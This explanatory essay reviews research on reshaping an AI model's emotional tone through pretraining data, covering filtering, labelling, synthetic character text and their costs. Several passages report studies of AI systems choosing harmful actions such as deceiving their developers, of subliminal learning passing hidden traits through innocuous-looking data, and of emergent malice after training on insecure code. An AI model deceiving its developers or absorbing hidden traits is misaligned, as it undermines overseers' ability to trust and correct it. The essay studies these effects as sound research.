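5. Post-train the new model without teaching it the tone again.

The definition in the first step determines which texts are removed. A psychiatry textbook can discuss grief at length in a flat tone, while a football fan's comment can be ecstatic without naming an emotion. To change how a model writes, the developer would need to remove the comment and could keep the textbook. A classifier trained to detect emotional subject matter would remove the textbook and keep the comment.

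The amount of text to remove also depends on which emotions the developer wants to prevent. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, ran an emotion classifier on 10 million documents from RefinedWeb, a large web corpus. Most documents were neutral or happy, and the rest formed a long tail of other emotions. A developer who only wanted to prevent despair might only need to delete part of that tail, but preventing warmth as well would probably require deleting a lot of the happy text too.

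### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus has 10 trillion tokens and 20% of them are emotional. Suppose also that a filter removes 95% of the emotional tokens and wrongly removes 5% of the rest.

| | Emotional tokens | Neutral tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 2.0 trillion | 8.0 trillion | 10.0 trillion |
| Removed | 1.9 trillion | 0.4 trillion | 2.3 trillion |
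| Left | 0.1 trillion | 7.6 trillion | 7.7 trillion |

The filter discards 2.3 trillion tokens, 0.4 trillion of them neutral, and reduces the emotional share of the corpus from 20% to 1.3%. But it leaves 100 billion emotional tokens. By comparison, all the fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3 probably total about 2 billion tokens. Models can also learn from scattered fragments. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) points out that GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional phrases in English documents.

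A stricter filter would leave less emotional text but remove much more neutral text. If it caught 99% of the emotional tokens and wrongly removed 20% of the neutral ones, it would leave 20 billion emotional tokens and discard 3.58 trillion tokens in total. Compared with the first filter, it would remove 15 additional neutral tokens for each additional emotional token it caught.

The accuracy in this example is not pessimistic. A common measure of a classifier is its F1 score, which combines the share of the target text that it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The first filter's F1 score is 0.88. Rathi and Radford's best classifier for medical text scored 0.89 on web documents, and medicine is probably easier to recognise than emotion. (The two scores are only roughly comparable, because F1 depends on how common the target text is.)

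The filter's mistakes would also be systematic. It would probably miss understated emotion, such as irony, or a man telling his friends he's fine when he clearly isn't. If so, the new model's training data would contain few open expressions of grief and relatively many concealed ones. This would partly defeat the purpose of filtering for a developer who chose it because suppression might only hide the tone.

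Filtering takes much less computation than pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used less than 1% of their training computation to run a classifier that detected text about dangerous biology. A keyword search first cleared more than 90% of the documents, so the classifier only had to check the rest. A search for words like "happy", "sorry" and "love" would clear far fewer. If the classifier had needed to check every document, it might have used closer to 10% of the training computation, although the share would be smaller for a larger model.

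The main expense is pretraining the model again. A common rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetic operations at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the Gemma model that Soligo and colleagues made calmer, and the remaining 7.7 trillion tokens, this gives

$$6 \times (2.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (7.7 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{24}.$$

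Training the filtered model on 7.7 trillion tokens would take about 36 days on a thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion operations per second. The developer would also have to repeat all of the model's post-training and safety testing. The 280 pairs of replies that made Gemma's tone calmer contain about a million tokens, at a few thousand per pair, which is less than a millionth of the filtered model's training data.

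### Why emotion is harder to isolate than a technical topic

O'Brien and colleagues could begin with keywords because their topic, biology with possible military uses, has its own vocabulary. They had a large model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the topic, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. Many of the flagged documents were harmless. In a second set of data, used for the last part of pretraining, the keywords flagged 9.36% of documents, but the classifier confirmed only about half of these, or 4.96% of all documents in the set.

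Emotion has no vocabulary of this kind. "I kept her voicemail" contains no emotion word, and "I'm afraid the shop is closed" contains one but isn't about fear. The feeling often depends on who is speaking and what has just happened, so a classifier that sees only the sentence will often get it wrong. Human labellers would also disagree about many passages, such as a polite complaint to a council or a eulogy that mostly lists the dead man's jobs.

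Emotional text is also spread through the corpus and teaches many other things. A model learns from dialogue how people take turns, clear up misunderstandings and answer the question somebody meant to ask. Fiction shows why people lie, forgive or change their minds. Reviews describe what customers wanted and didn't get. Removing emotional text would damage historical writing too, since it's hard to explain a bread riot without mentioning that people were hungry and angry.

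Advice forums may be the worst loss. Suppose a user writes that he has given away his books and feels much lighter. The message sounds cheerful, but an experienced listener might worry, because giving away possessions can be a warning sign of suicide. A model can learn that connection from accounts of what happened to others who did the same, and those accounts are usually full of emotion.

A model trained on less emotional text might also understand such text less well. Existing models already seem to do worse on it. Reichman and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B factual questions about passages in different tones. It answered 48% correctly for neutral passages, 36% for happy ones and 31% for angry ones. After fine-tuning on the dataset, the figures rose to 58%, 45% and 42%, but the gap remained. However, these were different passages by human writers, not one passage rewritten in several tones,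 so the emotional ones may have been harder for other reasons, such as figurative language.

### Experiments on removing knowledge

The best results for data filtering come from experiments on specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, some on the full corpus and some on filtered versions. The strictest filter deleted every document flagged by its keyword list, including 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining corpus.

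The filtered models did no better than chance on a test of the unwanted biology that required them to assess each possible answer separately. They showed no apparent loss of unrelated knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted relearning the biology far better than models that had received only protective post-training.

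A developer would want the same result for tone: a model that lacks the unwanted behaviour, is hard to push back into it and is otherwise normal. But the researchers also found that a filtered model could use the missing knowledge when a passage in the prompt supplied it. Similarly, a model trained on little emotional text might still copy the tone of a user's emotional message, and a developer can't filter what users write.

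Rathi and Radford tried a more precise method. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and filtered out medicine while trying to preserve biology. Instead of deleting whole documents, they labelled individual tokens and treated the medical ones in one of two ways:

- With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them.
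- With removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

Both forms of token filtering preserved more ability in biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. They also became more effective as the models grew. With the filtered tokens removed, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

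Loss masking seems especially suitable for tone. In a thread about a bereavement, a developer could mask only the condolences, so that the model would still process them as context but wouldn't be trained to produce them. Rathi and Radford warn that a model might still form a useful representation of the masked material. This was a drawback for them because they were trying to remove medical ability, but it could help a developer who wants a model to recognise grief without sounding sad. However, condolences also show how people interpret a message, so a model that never had to predict them would get less training in working out what the bereaved person needs.

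Getting accurate labels would also be difficult. When Rathi and Radford randomly changed some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filtering much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text and training larger models, but removing more text also reduced performance on other subjects. However, a classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked nearly as well as one trained on labels for each token, so a developer might be able to start from people's judgements of whole messages.

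The experiment also shows how a filtered model might respond to a subject largely missing from its training data. When Rathi and Radford asked their models common health questions, some replies were circular and others were fluent but false. The models could still identify medical questions, and those trained with removal learned to refuse them about twice as reliably as unfiltered models did. But they were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model trained on little emotional text might likewise detect that a message was unusual but be unable to distinguish grief from anger.

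A model trained without emotional language might not even recognise it. Rathi and Radford think their models recognised medicine because its tokens were unfamiliar, unlike those of toxic language, whose words also appear in harmless contexts. Emotional language is similar to toxic language, since words like "lost", "home" and "sorry" appear in all kinds of text. They expect that filtering could also change less clearly defined traits, such as a model's character, but they didn't test this.

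### Toxic text as a closer comparison

Toxic language is a better comparison for emotional tone than medicine or biology, because it is partly a manner of writing and can appear on any subject. Filtering out toxic language has had much worse results than filtering out those two subjects.

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. In one set of experiments, they scored web documents for toxicity from 0 to 1 and removed those above a chosen threshold. In another, they removed documents that a quality classifier scored low. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions and compared it with a model trained on the full corpus.

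| Documents removed | Text left | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +1.7% |
| The lowest in quality | 73% | +1.2% |

The second toxicity filter removed about as much text as the filter in the worked example, and question answering became slightly worse. The smaller corpus probably wasn't the only reason, because the quality filter removed even more text and the results improved. In these corpora, highly toxic documents tended to be longer and better written than others, and books contained more profanity and sexual content than any other source. Emotional text may also be longer and better written than other text. A filter for it would remove many novels and memoirs but keep many product listings.

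The models trained on heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity. The models that recognised it best were trained on data from which the least toxic documents had been removed. A developer who filtered out emotional text should likewise expect a model with a flatter tone but a poorer understanding of upset users.

Longpre and colleagues mainly compared models by their pretraining data and fine-tuned them only for particular tests. A developer would also post-train the model, which could change the result. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the two stages together in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They started with about 20 billion tokens of fairly clean web text and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the corpus. Every mixture had the same amount of clean text, so a shortage of it couldn't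 explain any differences between the models. They trained two models with about a billion parameters on each mixture.

The table compares models trained only on the clean text with models whose corpus was 10% 4chan. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure the toxicity of their replies to a set of partly abusive prompts.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
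| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic language | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the models whose training data included 4chan were more toxic than those trained on clean text, but after any of the treatments they were less toxic. Strong steering made the 4chan models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering did little damage and still left them less toxic than strongly steered models trained on clean text. Training on clean text also didn't eliminate toxicity, since the untreated score was 41.4.

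Li and colleagues think that a model represents a concept more distinctly when it has seen more examples of it. A model has more concepts to represent than it has independent directions in its activations, so some concepts must share. The researchers measure how entangled a concept $i$ is with the others by

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If $E_i$ is 0, the concept has a direction to itself. If it is 0.8, steering the model by one unit along $v_i$ also moves it 0.8 units along the direction of some other concept, or directly away from it. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

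If this explanation is right, removing most of the emotional text could leave a model with a representation of emotion that is mixed up with unrelated concepts. Steering the model away from sadness might then also suppress something the developer wants to keep. But the direct evidence from the larger models is modest. When 4chan posts were added, simple classifiers that read toxicity from the models' attention heads became only about one percentage point more accurate on average. Accuracy improved most clearly in a small number of heads, which are the ones steering uses.

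The benefit for steering was greatest when 4chan made up 10% of the corpus and shrank after that, so the result doesn't show that more emotional text is always better. Ordinary corpora probably contain more than enough for a model to represent emotion clearly, and the danger is in removing almost all of it. The models were also far smaller than today's assistants, and a single abusive forum is easier to separate from other text than every expression of feeling on the web.

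O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering worked so well for biology and so poorly for toxicity because specialist knowledge consists of precise facts from a small part of the corpus. A model can't reconstruct those facts if they are filtered out. A propensity, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise facts, and a model may need to understand such behaviour to avoid it reliably. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but emotional tone clearly belongs with the propensities, since writing "I'm so sorry" doesn't require rare facts.

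### Models trained on restricted text

The most direct test would be to pretrain a model on text with very little emotion, such as textbooks and reference works, and measure the tone of its writing. No published experiment seems to have done this. The closest experiments changed the training text for other reasons.

Longpre and colleagues removed one type of source at a time from the Pile. Without books, the models' text was less toxic, but their scores on common-sense questions fell by 6.5%. Much of that drop may have had nothing to do with fiction or emotion, because removing computer code reduced the same scores by 5.8%. Removing the social sources, which made up little more than 1% of the corpus, lowered the common-sense scores by 3.5% and hardly changed toxicity. None of these tests measured warmth, sadness or sympathy.

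Microsoft's phi-1.5, a small model from 2023, came closer to the experiment a developer would want. Microsoft trained it mostly on textbook-style material written by another language model. It did well for its size on questions about social situations, which shows that a model can learn a good deal about people without training on ordinary forums. But Microsoft had deliberately included material on daily life and on what people think and feel. The model that wrote the textbooks had also learned from human text, so phi-1.5 still learned about people indirectly from human writing. Microsoft tested it for toxic language but not for emotional tone.

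Other researchers have increased the role of emotional words in pretraining to improve models' understanding of emotion. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026), a thesis, describes two such projects. Both used models that learn by filling in hidden words, and hid words for emotions or opinions more often than other words. The models became better at classifying emotion or sentiment. This method is loosely the opposite of loss masking, because it gives a model more practice at predicting emotional words. The results suggest that a model with less practice would understand emotion less well, but neither project tested that.

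A proper experiment would need at least three models of the same size. Researchers would train the first on an ordinary corpus, the second on that corpus without its emotional text, and the third on that corpus with an equal amount of text removed at random. The third model would show how much of any change was due to the smaller corpus. Researchers would then give all three the same post-training and compare their replies to neutral and distressed users.

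Anyone who removed the emotional text would also need to test the model's social understanding separately from its tone. One option is *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), a set of 38,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. In one, Jordan leans towards Tracy before telling her a secret, and the model has to choose the reason, which is that Jordan didn't want anyone else to hear. A model trained without emotional text might get such questions right and still fail to notice that a user was in trouble, so it would also need testing in real conversations.

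### How the tone could return

Even with a perfect filter on the pretraining data, post-training data could put the tone back, especially if it included conversations with existing assistants. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, for example, includes many real ChatGPT conversations, and some of the replies will contain apologies and sympathy. The developer would have to filter these too, or write new examples in a plainer style.

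Chatbot transcripts in pretraining text pose the same problem, because a classifier trained on human writing may not recognise the emotion in them. It could, for example, remove a person's angry blog post but keep a chatbot's polite condolences.

Developers also use models to write training data on purpose, and might do so to replace the 2.3 trillion missing tokens. Deleting every emotional passage from the model-written data might still not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may answer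 "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The reply is enthusiastic as well as favourable to cats, so the numbers may have passed on a tone along with the preference.

According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect with computer code and with models' written reasoning. Ordinary filtering can't prevent it. The experiments in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) used 10,000 examples from which the researchers had removed any visible reference to the trait.

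The information seems to lie partly in which numbers the teacher prefers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports a test on small models in which the researchers replaced every number in the teacher's lists with one drawn at random, weighted by how often the teacher had begun a list with each number. This removed any information in the order of the numbers, yet the new lists kept 40% to 92% of the original effect.

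Another explanation connects the effect to steering. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises work by Blank and colleagues, who found that the instruction to the teacher acts much like a vector added to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Emotion vectors can change a model's tone in the same way, so a warm teacher could plausibly pass on its warmth through dry-looking data. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that traits related to the teacher's often become stronger in the student too. But the examples in these papers are mostly preferences for things like animals and colours, and none shows the transfer of a general emotional tone.

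Subliminal learning would probably be a minor problem for a newly pretrained model, because the effect normally requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Here the teacher would be an older model with different parameters. Cloud and colleagues' attempts to transfer traits between different models mostly failed. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites later work in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, carried a trait between models with different designs. The effect may also depend on fine-tuning with LoRA, as the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* claims. If so, model-written text would be less risky in pretraining, which changes all the parameters. For now, openly sympathetic chatbot replies are a much more obvious way for the tone to return than hidden patterns in numbers.

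Preference training could bring back the tone without any emotional examples from outside the model. The invented model described earlier answers a bereaved dog owner with sympathy 80% of the time. If filtering lowered this to 5%, the odds of sympathy would be 1 to 19. If judges preferred sympathy enough for preference training to multiply those odds by 20, the rate would rise to about 51%. A stronger preference or longer training could raise it much further.

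The developer could avoid this by rewarding plain replies instead, but that would also work on an ordinary model. An equally strong preference for plain replies would cut the rate to about 17% in the ordinary model and about 0.3% in the filtered one. Filtering divides the odds by 76 in this example, and the developer could get the same reduction in the ordinary model by increasing the reward for plain replies, without pretraining a new model.

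## Can developers change what the data teaches without removing it?

A developer could keep emotional text in the training data but change what the model learns from it by labeling the emotional passages, adding text that shows other ways of responding, or writing characters whose manner the Assistant might pick up. Researchers have tried versions of all three, mostly to make models safer or less abusive rather than less emotional.

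### Labelling the text

Conditional training puts a tag in front of each passage of training text, so that the model learns what kind of writing follows each tag. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used it against toxic language. They took 1.95 million documents from the Pile and had a classifier score every sentence. Acceptable sentences got a "good" tag and the others a "bad" one. For sentences $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with tags $c_1, \dots, c_n$, training then maximised

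$$\log \pi(c_1, x_1, c_2, x_2, \dots, c_n, x_n),$$

which is ordinary next-token prediction on tagged text. To get clean writing from the finished model, the team started it off with the "good" tag.

The 100 invented replies to the dog owner illustrate how this would affect tone. Eighty are sympathetic. Suppose a classifier tags 95% of those 80 as emotional, and also 5% of the other 20.

| Tag | Sympathetic replies | Other replies | Share that are sympathetic |
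|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 76 | 1 | 99% |
| Plain | 4 | 19 | 17% |

A model that learned these proportions perfectly would write a sympathetic reply 17% of the time when given the "plain" tag. A filter using the same classifier would delete the 77 replies tagged as emotional and leave the same 23, so a model trained on the filtered data would also write a sympathetic reply 17% of the time. In principle, the two methods produce the same tone, and both inherit the classifier's mistakes. But the labelled model also trains on the other 77 replies, which teach it what bereaved people need to hear.

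In Korbak and colleagues' experiment, labelling reduced toxicity more than filtering did. Their models were tiny, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens of text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity score of what the models wrote was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, the labelling method. Filtering gave the second-lowest score. The labelled model was also slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, while the filtered model was worse. However, filtering worked better than labelling when the aim was tidy Python code.

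Korbak and colleagues also trained models normally on the first 50% or 90% of the data and used tags only for the rest. These models stayed more toxic than the one trained with tags from the beginning. This result seems to favor acting early, but it may not hold for newer methods. DPO, which was developed after this experiment, removed most of Gemma's outbursts with 280 pairs of replies.

A model trained on labelled text can still produce the unwanted kind. When another model searched over ten rounds for prompts that would provoke toxic replies, the labelled model's toxicity scores stayed up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's, but they were still rising at the end. This is a weakness for controlling toxicity, but it may be partly an advantage for tone, because a novelist could ask the same model for a furious letter.

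A recent successor to this method uses comments instead of tags. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, kept the harmful documents in a 500-billion-token corpus and inserted short reflections into all of them and into a sample of harmless ones, about 10% of documents in total. Another model wrote the reflections in the first person, following a written set of values, and a marker before each one identified the speaker as the assistant. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added 0.55% to the training text. Post-training then used 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answered in the same character.

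The team compared this with ordinary pretraining, with pretraining that ignored the harmful documents, and with adding the reflections only near the end. Models with 3 billion parameters that were trained on the reflections throughout followed the written values best and made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Adding the reflections only near the end didn't improve choices in the dilemmas, but it protected at least as well against attempts to trick the model into giving harmful answers. The benefits shrank when the replies used in post-training didn't match the character from pretraining. If this holds for tone, a developer who wrote a plain-spoken character into the corpus would lose some of the benefit by post-training on effusive replies.

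Minder and colleagues measured values and safety, not tone, but their format would suit tone well. After a furious review, developers could add a reflection in the Assistant's voice explaining that the writer is angry because the refund is three weeks late. This would train the model to recognise anger without training it to sound angry.

### Adding text about AI

A developer can also leave the existing documents alone and add new ones. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether training on text about AI systems changes how a model behaves when told that it is one. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. In some versions, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic articles, stories and textbook chapters about AI systems choosing between a safe action and a harmful one, such as deceiving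 their developers. Every model then chose between two actions in thousands of similar scenarios.

| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, base model | Harmful choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% |
| Ordinary, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 9% |

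(The post-trained models also had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.)

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. The researchers had written the new documents around the test scenarios, which would inflate the result, but harmful choices also fell from 40% to 6% in base models on 1,503 questions that had no matching documents. Adding the examples lowered average scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

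Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining made fewer harmful choices after post-training than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, as seems to have happened with the posts from 4chan. But when they added the same kind of text only near the end of pretraining, the finished assistant made harmful choices 42% to 43% of the time, so the timing matters, though nobody can yet explain why.

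None of this work measured tone. The closest evidence is a personality questionnaire, on which the base models hardly differed in traits such as extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They differed more on darker traits such as psychopathy, but post-training removed most of those differences. Text about high-stakes decisions therefore seems to change little beyond those decisions. To change tone, a developer would probably need text that shows the desired tone, and would have to check that the effect survived post-training.

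The effects of adding documents to the training data may not survive later training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) summarises several studies that added documents between pretraining and post-training. In one, the effects persisted through reinforcement learning. In another, they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason at length, and the documents brought no clear improvement in realistic conversations. *Alignment Pretraining* didn't include reasoning training, now a large part of how developers make assistants.

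### Teaching the model who speaks that way

Anthropic's study of emotion vectors proposes adding examples of healthy emotional regulation to pretraining data, including some with AI characters. For example, an engineer whose test fails for the sixth time might say it's disappointing and then look for the cause. This would teach composure rather than emotional flatness, since the engineer still says how the failure feels.

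In its paper on the persona selection model, Anthropic proposes adding new kinds of AI character to the training data, because existing ones such as the Terminator and HAL 9000 are poor role models. Some traits a developer might want, such as being comfortable with having no lasting memory or with being switched off, are also rare in any fiction. The company has already trained models on stories about such characters in a separate stage after pretraining. It also sees its published constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants Claude to have, as partly an attempt to create a new kind of AI character that post-training can draw out.

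A model can sometimes learn a manner of speaking from descriptions of it, without examples. Anthropic cites a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German. A developer might add articles to the training data that describe an assistant as plain-spoken, although that is a much vaguer description than responding in German.

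The most relevant test since these proposals is *Story Imprinting* (2026), which examined how stories about human characters affect the Assistant. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, on 4,000 short stories in which one person helps another with either a spreadsheet or a personal crisis. The helper always helped well and never mentioned a preference, but the narration hinted at one, for example by describing fingers that paused over the keyboard. The researchers then asked the Assistant to choose between spreadsheet tasks and emotional support.

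| Helper's body language in the stories | Assistant chooses emotional support |
|---|---|
| Likes spreadsheets, dislikes giving support | 34% |
| Neutral | 57% |
| Likes giving support, dislikes spreadsheets | 84% |

The Assistant had picked up an attitude that no character had stated. Writers of plain-spoken characters risk the same effect. If the narration shows a helper stiffening whenever someone cries, the Assistant might learn to avoid people who are upset, even if everything the helper says is kind.

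Helpful characters influenced the Assistant more than dismissive ones did. In another experiment, polite, helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive, unhelpful characters had another. After training on both, the Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. The pattern also held when the habits were talking like a pirate and speaking Shakespearean English, so characters can pass on a style of speech as well as a topic. A calm, capable nurse who wastes no words would therefore probably be a better model for a plain tone than a curt, unhelpful clerk.

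In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters influenced the Assistant no more than stories about people did. So developers may not need to write many new stories about AI characters, and could look for existing stories about suitable people instead.

These results seem to conflict with *Alignment Pretraining*, where fiction worked badly. One of its story collections consisted of public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. The novels averaged about 169,000 tokens, mostly plot and scenery. The stories in *Story Imprinting* were 500 to 1,000 words long and consisted almost entirely of one person helping another, much like a conversation with an assistant. *Story Imprinting* also fine-tuned finished assistants instead of pretraining new models. When it trained a base model on similar stories mixed with ordinary pretraining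 text, the effect was substantially weaker.

### What a plain-toned AI character would need

Many AI characters in fiction speak plainly, but they are often dangerous or unhappy. HAL stays polite and even-voiced while he kills the crew. Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, speaks flatly and longs to be human, so his manner seems like a deficiency. A model trained on such stories could learn to associate a flat tone with these traits. Making the Assistant sound flatter might then make it more likely to act like those characters, just as training on insecure code seems to have made models more likely to act like a malicious one.

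New text would have to separate the tone from the menace and the longing, through many scenes in which an AI speaks plainly and is also kind, competent and content with what it is. Some users should be distressed, so that the model learns to respond to feeling without imitating it. If a man says cheerfully that he has given away all his books, the AI should notice the possible danger and ask him directly whether he is thinking of suicide. When someone asks whether it has feelings, it should say that the question is unsettled rather than deny having any, and the narration shouldn't hint at a secret sorrow.

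The existing stories would still be there, but new text would need to outweigh only the passages that compete with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus contains a million passages about plain-spoken AI characters, and that 70% of these characters are menacing or want to be human. To reduce that share to 10%, a developer would need to add 6 million passages about characters who are neither. At 500 tokens each, that is 3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. This calculation treats every passage as equally influential, which overstates the effect of the new ones, because people write reviews, jokes and arguments about a famous film for decades, and synthetic passages that resemble each other would teach the model less than their number suggests.

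### Fixing a personality early

Developers who write a character into pretraining data choose a personality long before anyone uses the product, and preferences can change in the meantime. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o for being too agreeable, and by August it was making GPT-5 warmer. Other companies may also build on the same base model, and a tone that suits a tax adviser could be wrong for a children's tutor.

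How serious this is depends on how well the early choice resists later training. If post-training can easily override the character, the developer can easily correct a mistake, but there was little reason to put the character in the corpus. Supporters of the method want the character to last, but if post-training can't override it, the developer is stuck with any mistake until the next pretraining run. Labelling avoids much of this problem because one model learns both tones and the developer can choose between them later.

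Adding the text late is a possible compromise. *Alignment Pretraining* trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them about well-behaved AI. After post-training, the assistant made harmful choices 9% of the time, the same rate as with ten times as much of this text spread throughout training. Minder and colleagues found that adding text early worked better for values but not for resisting manipulation, and it's unclear whether tone would follow the pattern for values or the one for resisting manipulation.

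A first test of tone could take little compute. Researchers could take a finished base model of the same size, train one copy on a billion tokens that include stories about plain-spoken helpers and another on matching stories about effusive ones, then give both the same post-training. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the extra training would take about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations per copy, or roughly 29 hours on a single chip that performs 400 trillion operations per second. Researchers would also have to compare how well each copy recognises distress.
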